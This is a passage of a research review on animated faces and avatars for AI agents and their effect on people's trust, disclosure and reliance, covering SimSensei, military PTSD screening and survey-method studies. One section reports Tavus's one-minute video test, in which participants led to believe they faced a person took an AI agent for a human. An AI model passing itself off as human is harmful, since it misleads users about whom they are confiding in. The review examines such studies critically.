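# How Animated Faces and Embodied Avatars Change Trust in AI, Disclosure to It and Reliance on It

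## What talking faces are, and how trust, disclosure and reliance are measured

An embodied conversational agent is a computer program that converses with people through a visible face or body, using speech, gaze, facial expression or gesture. Developers have built these agents to serve as clinical interviewers (such as SimSensei), tutors, sales staff and companions, and more recently as the front end of general AI assistants. A virtual human is an agent of this kind made to look and act like a person, so a talking cartoon fox is an embodied conversational agent but not a virtual human. The avatar is the agent's visible figure.

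Some psychologists use "avatar" only for a figure that a person controls, and call a figure that software controls an "agent". Product makers use "avatar" for both. Here it means a figure controlled by software unless a human operator is mentioned. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person chooses what the figure says while the participant believes that a program is choosing. Such a study can show how people react to a face on a screen, but a human supplies the conversational skill.

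Researchers disagree about how a talking face affects people. Some think it puts people at ease, so they disclose more. Others think it makes people feel watched, so they change their answers to look better. A third view is that a face changes how people rate a system but has little effect on their behavior, and a fourth is that it leads people to trust a system more than it deserves. Each view has experimental support, partly because the experiments measured different things and compared the face with different alternatives.

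### How a talking face works

Most real-time systems are cascades, or chains of separate programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes a reply. A speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud, and an animation model moves the mouth and head and changes the expression to match. Some systems also analyze the user's face through the camera. Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells video agents, has one model for turn-taking (when to wait and when to speak), another for drawing the face, and a third that converts the user's expression, tone and gaze into signals for the rest of the system.

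Animation models differ in how much information they use, and the simplest use only sound. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a research tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice service and picks the avatar's expression, such as happy, surprised or concerned, from the loudness and rhythm of the voice. The avatar can therefore look concerned even though the software choosing its expression hasn't processed the meaning of the conversation. By contrast, Tavus says its Phoenix-4 model generates facial behavior from both the speech and the context of the conversation.

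A cascade works in turns, which is a structural weakness. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues) tested conversational systems on 237 clips from real two-person video calls. The cascaded avatars waited their turn properly, but they could not nod or murmur while the user was still talking, and they reacted 2.8 to 3.5 seconds later than the people in the original calls. It also tested voice models that receive the user's video. These models used the video when asked about it but otherwise largely ignored it. Giving such a model an attentive face would mislead users about how much it takes in.

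Newer systems merge the steps. Griffin, which Tavus released as a research preview on October 1, 2026, processes the user's audio and video continuously while producing its own. According to DeepTech深科技's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026), one part of the model decides more than once a second whether to speak, keep listening, give way, murmur agreement or stay silent, and a second part renders the voice and moving image, starting from a single reference photo. On the VideoFDB test, the preview version scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own reactions, compared with 3.92 for people. Its median response time was about 1.9 seconds, while people took roughly 0.9.

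Nods, follow-up questions and well-timed pauses build rapport, the sense of ease and mutual attention in a conversation. An experiment run ten years ago with a slow, scripted agent tested a face with few of these signals, so its result may not carry over to a system that produces them continuously.

### Products in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added animated 3D characters to its Grok chatbot app, where paying subscribers can talk with them (Hamada and Gu). These characters are companions, and the evidence on companion users is largely about attachment. In 2026, faces also appeared on assistants that people use for errands and office work. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal AI agent for everyone. By October 20, Tom's Guide's *Chatbots and agents like Muse are getting a face* treated avatars with faces as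 a rising trend.

Muse's live voice and avatar became available to users in the United States in early November. According to IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), a voice model generates both the words and how they are spoken, and an avatar model turns the same stream of data into lip movement, expression and gesture. The first sound and picture arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops talking. The default figure is a cartoon character called Jolly, which users can swap for a person, an animal or something else. They can also choose voice only, an avatar beside the chat or a full-screen face. Users can therefore talk to the same assistant with or without a face, but simply comparing the two groups would mislead, since people who pick the face probably differ from people who don't.

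Businesses also use talking faces. DeepTech深科技 reports that more than 150,000 developers and companies use Tavus's commercial platform, mainly for job interviews, sales, training and customer service. Griffin is not yet part of that platform.

Tavus' *Griffin* announcement states that 48% of people believed Griffin was a real person after a one-minute video call. It calls Griffin the first model to pass a real-time video Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Tavus ran the study itself. It recruited participants in the United States and Europe through an outside research platform and told them that they would talk for a minute with another participant about what they were looking forward to that year. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ научился притворяться человеком*, describes the survey that followed. Participants recounted what their partner had said,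 then rated how natural the conversation was, how far they trusted the partner and whether they felt heard. Tavus waited until the end to ask whether it had occurred to them that the partner might be an AI, then told everyone the truth.

Of the 54 people who spoke with Griffin-Lite, the preview version, 26 (48%) took it for a human. Under the same procedure, Tavus's previous system fooled 1 person in 41, and the difference is too large to put down to luck. The 48% is imprecise, because with 54 people, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 35% to 61%. Tavus also ran no calls with real people, so the result can't show how close to a person Griffin comes. That comparison matters because people sometimes mistake real humans for machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* found that, in five-minute text conversations, participants judged GPT-4 human 54% of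 the time and actual humans only 67% of the time.

Tavus's participants were not trying to detect a machine either. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing's original test is harder for a machine than a one-on-one conversation, because the judge questions both a person and a machine and can compare them directly. Tavus's participants could make no such comparison, and their cover story suggested they were talking to a person. More than half said afterwards that it had not occurred to them during the call that they might be talking to an AI. The result is good evidence that an unsuspecting person can mistake a current video agent for a human over one minute. It does not show that the face made anyone trust the agent more, because both systems Tavus tested had a face.

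### Computers as social actors

Explanations of why a face would matter to someone who knows it is software usually start with the work of Clifford Nass and colleagues, who argued from laboratory experiments that people treat computers as social actors. On this account, a small human cue such as a voice is enough to set off habits that people learned with other people, including politeness and gender stereotypes, even if they don't believe the computer is a person.

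Social presence is a related idea, but it refers to the feeling of being with someone rather than with a tool. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In one survey experiment, researchers asked respondents how much the interview had been like an ordinary conversation and how much it had been like dealing with a machine. A person could apply a social rule to a computer without feeling this, so a low presence score does not refute Nass's claim that people apply such rules.

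More social presence may encourage people to open up, as they might to a companionable partner. It may also lead to impression management, meaning that people shape their answers to look good to whoever receives them. The second effect appeared in an early experiment by Lee Sproull and colleagues, where people presented themselves more positively to a talking face than to a text display.

In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, first presented in 2001, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger doubted that such results would hold outside the laboratory. They gave 3,047 web users a questionnaire that showed a photograph of a male researcher, a photograph of a female researcher or just the study's logo at several points. Half of the respondents also got chatty, first-person feedback on their answers. The researchers counted embarrassing answers about matters such as drug use, heavy drinking and not voting,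 on a scale from 0 to 7. The averages were 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man's picture and 3.31 with the woman's, with no detectable difference between them. Scores on a standard impression management questionnaire did not change either. Only attitudes to gender roles shifted in the predicted direction. Respondents who saw the woman's picture gave the most egalitarian answers, but the shift was less than half a point on a scale from 8 to 24.

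The experiment had about 500 people in each version of the survey, while the laboratory studies typically had 10 or 20 per group, so it would have detected quite small effects. Its results are strong evidence against the claim that any human cue, however slight, will change what people admit. They are weaker evidence about talking faces, because the pictures did not move or speak and there was no conversation.

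### Trust, disclosure and reliance

Most of these studies measure trust by asking participants how far they agree with statements such as "I could depend on this system." The wording matters because a person may trust a system's accuracy but not its honesty, or trust both and still doubt that it keeps a secret. Many surveys of avatars measure something other than trust. In Tavus' *Avatar Arena* (2026), participants rated seven statements from −2 to +2 after each call, including whether they enjoyed the call and whether the avatar felt human. They could rate an avatar highly on both without trusting it. Behavioral measures of trust give participants something to lose. In an investment game, for example, researchers measure how much money a participant hands to a partner who may return a larger sum or keep it all.

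A single trust rating, however high, can't show whether the trust is warranted, because warranted trust rises and falls with how reliable, honest or private the system actually is. Experimenters have to vary the system's quality, for example by comparing an adviser that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time, and check whether trust changes with it. If a face raises trust in both advisers by the same amount, the increase is unrelated to quality.

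Disclosure means revealing personal or sensitive facts. In law and policy, the word also refers to a notice that one is talking to an AI, but "label" is clearer for that. Some researchers use questionnaires to ask how willing people would be to discuss topics such as their debts or drinking. Others measure what people actually say by counting admissions, measuring the length of answers or having coders rate how intimate the answers are. The results of the two methods can differ because people don't always accurately predict what they would reveal.

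Survey researchers generally treat more admissions of embarrassing behavior as more honest reporting, reasonably assuming that few people falsely report using cocaine. In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), respondents hear recorded questions over headphones and enter their answers into a computer, without seeing a face. Tourangeau and colleagues summarize the general finding that people disclose more sensitive information in computerized self-interviews, with or without a voice, than to human interviewers or on paper forms. People may therefore disclose more to an animated face than to a human interviewer, but still less than to a recorded voice alone.

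Reliance is acting on what the system says, as distinct from calling it trustworthy. The standard design has participants answer a question, see the system's advice and answer again. For numerical questions, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

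Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, so an experiment can measure it only if some of the advice is wrong. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 questions out of 100 and wrong on 20. Without a face, people follow it on 64 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. With a face, they follow it on 72 and 14. Overreliance rises from 50% to 70%, and the gap between how often people accept good and bad advice shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. An experimenter who measured only total reliance would see it rise from 74 questions to 86 and could mistake this for an improvement.

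### What to compare the face with

The easiest experiment compares a talking face with text. This is a bundled comparison, because the face comes with other changes, mainly a voice. Text also lets people go at their own pace and reread. In an early study by Janet Walker and colleagues, people who answered questions from a talking face spent more time, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than people who read the same questions as text. The voice alone might explain all of these differences. Comparing a face with text is still the right test for a company deciding whether to replace its chat window with a video agent, since its customers will get all of the changes together.

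To isolate the effect of the visible figure, the experimenter has to compare a face with voice alone, keeping the voice and timing the same. That is hard to do with a live language model. If the face makes people talk differently, the model's replies change too, and after a few turns the two groups have had different conversations. Hamada and Gu explain that the experiment then measures a total effect, which includes any effects the face has by changing the conversation. Measuring the direct effect of the face requires fixed content, such as the same recorded speech for everybody, which rules out a real conversation. Statistical adjustment can't solve this problem in the live version. The face itself may have made the conversation more interesting, so adjusting for how interesting it was undoes the benefit of assigning people at random. A still picture is a useful third condition because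 it separates the effect of movement from the effect of having something to look at.

In a belief-framing experiment, everyone meets the same face, behaving the same way, but half of the participants are told that software controls it and the other half that a person does. Any average difference between the groups must come from what they were told, so this is the cleanest way to test whether people hold back because they think somebody is listening. It can't measure the effect of the face itself, because both groups see the same one. It also depends on participants believing what they are told, and excluding those who don't can leave two groups that are no longer alike. In Tavus's Griffin study, everyone was told that their partner was another participant, so there was no comparison group that knew it was an AI.

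Combining the last two designs gives four groups. Participants either see a face or don't, and are told they are talking to either software or a person. If a face makes people guarded mainly because it suggests a human observer, it should have little effect on those who already believe a person is listening, and more on those who believe only software is.

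## The view that a virtual interviewer helps people open up

Patients often hide things a doctor needs to know, such as drug use or thoughts of suicide, because they fear the doctor will think less of them. Questionnaires reduce that fear but can't build rapport. Jonathan Gratch, Gale Lucas, Albert Rizzo and others at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies argued that a virtual human could do both. They built on the work of Timothy Bickmore, whose "relational agents" use small talk and expressions of sympathy to form a working relationship with patients.

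### Presence, belief and rapport

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) explains the argument through three factors. Rapport makes people more forthcoming, while "mere presence" and "mere belief" make them less honest. Mere presence means that another person is in the room. Mere belief means that the speaker thinks somebody is judging the answers as they come, whether or not anybody is.

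Older survey research separates the effect of an interviewer's presence from the effect of believing that a person will learn the answer. In one technique, an interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People respond more honestly when the interviewer is in the room but doesn't learn the answer. In another study, people who communicated by computer from separate rooms disclosed more than people who met face to face, even though they knew a person was at the other end. People also admit more on private questionnaires than to an interviewer, but these questionnaires remove rapport as well as both of the other factors.

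| Way of asking | Person in the room | Belief that a person is judging | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private questionnaire | No | No | Little or none |
| Virtual human that people think a person controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual human that people think is automatic | No | No | Yes |

If this account is right, people should disclose most to a virtual human that they think is automatic. Comparing it with a virtual human that they think a person controls tests the effect of belief, and comparing it with a questionnaire tests the effect of rapport. The USC group published the first test in 2014 and the second in 2017. Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that the account may be flawed because a lifelike figure may itself encourage people to manage the impression they make. Experiments test this objection by removing the face.

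### How Ellie conducts an interview

SimSensei interviews people about symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) through Ellie, a virtual woman on a screen. Ellie begins with easy questions meant to build rapport, such as "Where are you from originally?" In the clinical phase that follows, she asks about sleep, mood and other symptoms. She ends with questions about pleasant things, such as what the person is most proud of, to avoid leaving people in a low mood.

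*SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team based the design of Ellie, the virtual interviewer, on observations of people. The team first recorded 120 face-to-face interviews and saw that the interviewers worked hard at being good listeners. It then ran 140 interviews in which two hidden operators controlled Ellie, one choosing her words and the other her nods and expressions, because a single person could not manage both. The automatic version imitates the operators' choices with fairly simple rules.

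Ellie has about 100 fixed utterances, including 60 main questions. The program understands little of what people tell it. It sorts their sentences into types, looks up each word in a dictionary to estimate whether the tone is positive or negative, and checks for a few expected answers, such as the names of well-known cities. In one interview, Ellie asked how a participant had been feeling lately. The participant replied, "Not good at all," and the program asked for more because the answer had lasted less than four seconds. The participant then talked at length about leaving prison and regretting past decisions, and Ellie said "I'm sorry" because the program had detected a negative tone.

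A camera and microphone track the user's head, smile and voice, and the software uses these signals to time Ellie's nods and smiles. The hidden operators could also make Ellie look concerned or say "wow!", but the developers left these reactions out of the automatic version. Choosing them well requires a good understanding of what the person means, and the developers thought a wrong reaction was riskier than none. The sensors are also meant to detect outward signs of distress, such as reduced head movement, that might help a clinician make a diagnosis.

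Despite these limits, people felt comfortable with Ellie. On a standard rapport questionnaire, the automatic version scored 75.43, about the same as the human interviewers in the face-to-face sessions (74.42). The version controlled by hidden operators scored highest, at 80.71. About 88% of people who met the automatic version said they were willing to share information with it, although only 27.5% thought it could sense their body language. The comparison with human interviewers is rough, because the team collected the three sets of interviews at different stages of the project and the volunteers may have differed. In a later study, however, participants rated live interviewers as significantly more empathetic than an automated one, even when the live interviewer followed a script, according to the University of Reading's *Digital mental health tools need human touch*.

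Experiments that vary the listening behaviors give better evidence that they matter. Bickmore's relational agents express sympathy, make small talk and tell the user things about "themselves" to encourage the user to do the same. Gratch and colleagues report that such agents produced more rapport than agents without these behaviors, and that people liked them more as a result. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which virtual interviewers created more rapport when their nods and murmurs fitted the conversation than when the same signals came at random. Rapport also seems to affect what people say. In his retrospective, *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing*, Gratch (2025) recalls that people gave significantly more personal information to agents with appropriate nods, gaze and murmurs than to agents without them. These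 findings support the rapport part of the account, but they don't show that an agent needs a body, because they concern how it should behave once it has one.

### The 2014 test of belief

In a 2014 experiment, Gratch and colleagues had 239 adults recruited through Craigslist talk with Ellie, a virtual interviewer. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group that Ellie was an AI program that used "a complex series of equations" to choose its replies. They told the other participants that Ellie was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them. They told all participants that the system preserved their anonymity.

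The researchers also varied who really controlled Ellie. Whichever story participants had heard, the automatic program controlled Ellie for some of them and the hidden operators did for others. This 2 × 2 design meant that some people thought they were alone with a machine while a person was choosing its words, and others thought a person was listening when the program was running by itself.

The analysis left out a large share of the participants. The researchers excluded 21 sessions because the hidden operators had found out which story the participant had heard. They also excluded about 64 people (by subtraction) whose later answer about who had controlled Ellie contradicted the story they had heard. This left 154 participants, 77 for each story. The system turned out to have failed in nine of their sessions, which reduced the total to 145. Another 11 people had not completed the fear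 questionnaire, so the analysis of fear covers 134.

That questionnaire measured fear of negative evaluation, the worry that the interviewer will think badly of you. The others measured impression management and how usable people found the system. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | Really automatic | Really run by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
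| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear (F(1,130) = 4.90, p = .03). They also did less impression management, though that result was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (F(1,141) = 3.88, p = .05). Whether a person or a computer actually ran Ellie had no detectable effect on either measure, but it did affect usability, probably because the automatic version made more mistakes.

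The paper gives the size of the effect on fear as d = 0.75, where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. That would be a fairly large effect, but the paper's other numbers imply one about half as big. For two groups of roughly equal size,

d ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ error degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39

Calculating d from the averages and standard errors gives a similar value, 0.38. The formula also reproduces the paper's own effect sizes for usability (0.30 for the story and 0.52 for the operator), so 0.75 is probably an error. With an effect of 0.39, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who expected a human listener would report more fear about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the story made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect size is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.73.

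The finding about the real operator is stronger than its small sample might suggest. People reported slightly less fear when a person was secretly in control, and the data make it unlikely that a hidden operator raised fear by more than about one point. Telling people that a person was in control raised it by two points, so what they believed mattered more than who was actually in control.

Some participants therefore felt safer because they thought only a program was listening, when a person was actually running Ellie from another room. Their comfort depended on what they had heard about their privacy rather than on how much they really had, which is one reason accurate AI labels matter.

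Fear and impression management scores are self-reports, and people can feel relaxed without revealing more. Lucas and her colleagues addressed this in a companion paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which used the video recordings. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), human coders judged that people who believed Ellie was automatic were more willing to disclose. Abrams (2014) reported in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* that facial-expression software also detected more intense sadness in this group. The interview had given people reason to be sad, with questions such as what they felt guilty about and which event they would like to erase from memory.

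These measures add useful evidence because they don't depend on participants' descriptions of themselves. However, they are not a count of what people admitted. They also come from the same experiment, so they are not an independent replication.

Every participant saw the same face, as in any belief-framing experiment, so the result can't show whether a face helps. No participant had a human interviewer in the room either, though the publicity suggested otherwise. Abrams wrote that patients are more willing to disclose personal information to virtual humans "than actual ones", and Hatmaker conveyed the same message in the Daily Dot article *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*.

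Participants who were told that a person was listening were told that this person was a stranger watching on a screen in another room. One participant complained afterward about the people listening in: "I don't even know these people". A hidden observer may be more unsettling than a doctor sitting across a desk. If so, the experiment overstates the benefit of talking to a machine instead of a doctor.

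The exclusions could push the result in the same direction. If self-conscious people are quicker to believe that somebody is watching, more of them would have passed the check in the group that heard about a human operator. That group would then have been more fearful to begin with.

### When believing in a machine helps

Later studies of chatbots without faces have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people tended to open up more to a chatbot that had a human name and was introduced as human, even when they suspected it was a bot. The effects were not dramatic, and people did not trust either chatbot significantly more than the other. No stranger was watching these participants on a screen, which may partly explain why the result points in the opposite direction from USC's.

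Another experiment came close to testing presence and belief separately. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* assigned 373 participants to a chatbot, a human reached through a computer or a human met face to face. Before adjusting for age and gender, it found no significant difference in how freely the three groups opened up. But the test of belief was weak, because many people who reached a human through the computer seem to have thought it was a machine. That group's average agreement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.12, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group and 3.10 in the face-to-face group.

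People also disagree about whether machines are less judgmental. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human. The 1,279 who chose the AI thought it much less judgmental than a human (d = 1.17), while the 615 who chose a human saw no difference. The USC account assumes that a machine feels like a safe listener, but in this study that was true only for people who had chosen the machine. A clinic that used a virtual interviewer for everyone would be serving both groups.

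Social anxiety might explain some of this variation, since socially anxious people worry more about how others see them. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch (2010) had 108 people answer ten personal questions, including what they felt most guilty about and what their most common sexual fantasy was. A third saw the interviewer on ordinary video, a third saw video reduced to outlines, and a third saw a virtual human that responded to their speech and head movements. Two coders rated how intimate the answers were.

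In the virtual human group, more socially anxious people disclosed more (β = 0.48), and anxiety accounted for about 19% of the variation in disclosure. Neither video group showed a reliable link. The experimenters had told participants that another person controlled the virtual human, so a belief that they were talking to a machine can't explain the result. They had also told participants that their own image would appear to the interviewer in the same form. People in the virtual human group therefore thought that they too were hidden behind an animated figure, which may have freed the anxious ones to talk.

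Kang and Gratch's analysis doesn't establish their conclusion that socially anxious people reveal more to a virtual human than to a person on video. They found a link between anxiety and disclosure in one group of 36 people and no reliable link in two others, but with groups that small, this pattern can arise by chance. They needed to test directly whether the link differed between the groups, and they report no such test.

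### Soldiers' reports of PTSD symptoms

Lucas and colleagues studied military personnel to test the value of rapport. American troops who return from deployment fill in an official health questionnaire that becomes part of their record. Many are reluctant to report PTSD symptoms on it because they fear losing a future posting or a security clearance. In an earlier study, soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as soldiers who filled in the official version. Lucas and her colleagues wanted to know whether troops would report even more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form.

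The studies covered three symptoms: nightmares or unwanted memories, avoiding reminders of a bad experience, and being jumpy or constantly on guard. In the first study, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had spent a year in Afghanistan answered questions about these symptoms three times. Technical failures reduced the number analyzed to 24. Participants filled in the official form within two days before or after the other two assessments. At the study site, they answered the same questions on a computer, with an assurance of confidentiality, and then talked to a virtual interviewer whose questions followed the same three phases as Ellie's. Two coders who did not know the participants' other answers decided whether each spoken reply amounted to a yes.

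The second study had 132 participants, all serving soldiers or veterans, and 126 completed everything. It did not include an official form because many participants had left the military or come home long before. The researchers used a standard PTSD scale to divide participants into low and high scorers. The table shows how many of the three symptoms people reported on average.

| Participants | Virtual interviewer | Anonymous form | Official form |
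|---|---|---|---|
| First study (24) | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Second study, everyone (126) | 1.21 | 1.05 | Not used |
| Second study, low scorers (64) | 0.53 | 0.17 | Not used |
| Second study, high scorers (62) | 1.92 | 1.95 | Not used |

In the first study, the 24 soldiers reported a total of 19 symptoms to the virtual interviewer, 8 on the anonymous form and 6 on the official one. They reported significantly more to the interviewer than on either the official form (p = .01) or the anonymous form (p = .04). In the larger second study, the average difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form shrank from 0.46 symptoms to 0.16 and was no longer significant (p = .08). There was a clear difference among low scorers (p < .001) but none among high scorers.

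People reported more symptoms in the interview than on the anonymous form, even though the interview was, if anything, less private, because the researchers recorded it on video. Anonymity alone therefore can't explain the difference. This gives some support to rapport as an explanation, but the interview also differed from the form in several other ways.

Everyone filled in the anonymous form before the interview. The form might have jogged their memories, and so might the interviewer's earlier questions about sleep and mood. Lucas and her colleagues accept that order could have affected the comparison with the anonymous form. They also point out that some soldiers in the first study completed the official form last, yet reported the fewest symptoms on it, which suggests that people don't simply report more each time they are asked. But soldiers had an obvious reason to hold back on the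 official form, regardless of when they filled it in.

The questions also differed. On the official form, soldiers first had to think of an experience that was "frightening, horrible, or upsetting" and then tick yes or no for each symptom. The virtual interviewer asked them to talk about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled", a much broader question. In the second study, the researchers gave the anonymous form the interviewer's exact wording, and the difference in results shrank. Even then, people ticked boxes on the form but spoke freely in the interview, where a follow-up question could bring out something they would not have ticked. An open-ended written form or a recorded voice asking the same questions might have had the same effect, and the researchers suggest testing an open-ended paper version.

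They interpret the result for low scorers as a sign that the virtual interviewer can detect people whom ordinary screening misses. This is plausible, since somebody who hides symptoms on one form will probably hide them on another, but the way they split the group could produce much the same pattern. The PTSD scale and the anonymous form were both questionnaires that people answered during the same visit. Anyone who was in a good mood that day, or who read the questions narrowly, would tend to score low on both. Low scorers on the scale therefore probably gave answers on the form that were a little too low, and they would tend to report more symptoms in an interview, whoever conducted it. High scorers would tend to report fewer for the same reason. If the interview raised everyone's reports by 0.16 symptoms, and these shifts added 0.2 for low scorers and subtracted 0.2 for high scorers, the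 results would be almost exactly those in the table.

Neither study checked the answers against a clinician's diagnosis, so the extra symptoms reported could include ordinary jumpiness as well as hidden PTSD. The second study also provides little evidence that the interview overcame serving soldiers' reluctance. Averaged over the form and the interview, serving soldiers reported only 0.16 symptoms, compared with 1.27 for veterans, but they may have been healthier. The interview's advantage over the form was not detectably different between the two groups.

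Later accounts have overstated the findings of the 2017 studies, as they did with the 2014 experiment. Gratch wrote in 2025 that a controlled study had shown soldiers disclosing more sensitive information to artificial interviewers than to human clinicians, but the 2017 studies compared a virtual interviewer with forms, not with human clinicians. Developers continue to build on the idea that virtual interviewers help people open up. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026) presents Molhim, an avatar for PTSD screening, and cites evidence that people may be more comfortable telling sensitive things to automated systems. Participants rated Molhim highly for respect and safety, but they had not talked to it themselves.

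### Trust among patients in Bordeaux

The USC studies measured fear and disclosure but not trust. The largest study in this line of work to measure trust is *Trust and acceptance of a virtual psychiatric interview* (Philip, Dupuy and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 318 outpatients at a sleep clinic in Bordeaux. A virtual woman on a tablet had interviewed 179 of them about depression and 139 about tobacco and alcohol. The agent spoke with a recorded human voice and followed a fixed decision tree.

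The Bordeaux team used a theory of trust that Bickmore had developed with Justine Cassell. It holds that people trust an agent if they find it credible (competent at its task) and benevolent (acting in their interest). Designers can suggest credibility with expert vocabulary or a professional appearance, and benevolence with greetings and small talk, so the team added small talk to its agent.

Of the patients, 68.2% gave the agent the top answer for benevolence, 79.2% rated it above two out of three for credibility, and 78.1% rated it above three out of five for satisfaction. But only 57% said they would be willing to talk to it again.

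The questionnaire helps to explain the gap. Its three "benevolence" questions asked whether the agent had understood the patient's answers, whether its questions were clear and whether the interview was pleasant. A patient could say yes to all three and still doubt that the agent would act in their interest or keep their answers private. The credibility questions asked whether the agent was competent and whether the patient would accept care from it in hospital and at home. Philip and colleagues found that credibility was the best predictor of willingness to return. This is less informative than it sounds, because being willing to accept care from the agent almost implies being willing to talk to it again.

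The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the face. In an earlier study by the same team, patients accepted a virtual agent better than a tablet questionnaire for diagnosing depression. But patients in the 2020 survey were less willing to return after the depression interview than after the tobacco and alcohol interview. The researchers suspected that the format was the reason, because the tobacco and alcohol interview used short, structured questions and patients found it easier to use.

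## The view that a face makes people more guarded

People report more illicit drug use and other embarrassing behavior when no interviewer asks the questions, so survey designers moved sensitive questions onto forms and computers. Survey researchers worry that an animated interviewer might undo the gain in candor. On this view, a face makes people feel they have an audience, so they think about how they look and adjust their answers to make a better impression. *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) cites the confessional booth and the psychoanalyst's couch, which both hide the listener's face so that people will speak candidly.

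In a 2014 USC study, people worried more about being judged when they thought a person was listening, which also fits this view. A figure that meets people's gaze and waits for a reply might prompt the same worry by making them feel observed, even if they know it is software. Testing that requires a comparison group without the face.

### Disclosure on computer forms

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer forms with paper forms or face-to-face interviews. On average, people disclosed more on the computer (d = 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and dropping six outlying studies lowered the average to 0.21.

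People disclosed more on a computer than in a face-to-face interview, with an effect size of 0.62, but the effect was only 0.20 compared with a paper form. A randomly chosen computer user would have disclosed more than a randomly chosen interviewee about 67% of the time, but more than a randomly chosen person with a paper form only about 56% of the time. The effect was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and perhaps larger when people sat alone at the computer (0.26 against 0.15, p = .10).

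All of this fits the idea that an audience makes people hold back. But most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways. For example, patients showed larger effects than students or other adults, perhaps because patients have more to fear from an honest answer or, as Weisband and Kiesler acknowledge, because they knew less about computers.

The effect also shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and it was lower still after that. Students, who presumably knew computers better than older adults did, didn't show a smaller effect, which counts against the idea that the public had become warier of computers. Weisband and Kiesler suggested that computer forms had come to look more like paper tests and so felt more like being evaluated, but they had too few descriptions of the old interfaces to check. They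 also mentioned an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen didn't inhibit people the way a real interviewer did. Tourangeau's team later got a similar result with photographs in a web survey.

Weisband and Kiesler had reservations about people disclosing more to computers. They feared that computers gave people a false sense of privacy, so they raised the possibility of putting a representation of the interviewer on the screen. If a person will read the answers, a reminder of this may make respondents more guarded, but it also lets them decide what to reveal with a better idea of who will see it.

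### Talking faces compared with text

The classic experiment on talking faces is reported in *When the Interface Is a Face* (Sproull, Subramani and colleagues, 1996). A computer gave people a career counseling interview, either as text or through a computer-generated face with a moving mouth. One version of the face was stern and another more pleasant. According to Tourangeau and colleagues, people interviewed by a talking face described themselves as less relaxed and less confident than people who read the text, and presented themselves in a more positive light.

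The audience account predicts both the unease and the flattering answers. However, the face came with speech, which can make people guarded by itself. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* reports an experiment in which either an automated system or a human interviewed people by text or voice, and nobody saw a face. People gave more of the most embarrassing answers in text than in voice (F(1,632) = 7.87) and more to the automated system than to the human (F(1,632) = 7.46). Both differences work out to about d = 0.22. Switching from text to voice therefore reduced candor about as much as switching from a machine to a person, and a voice alone could have produced at least part of what Sproull and colleagues saw.

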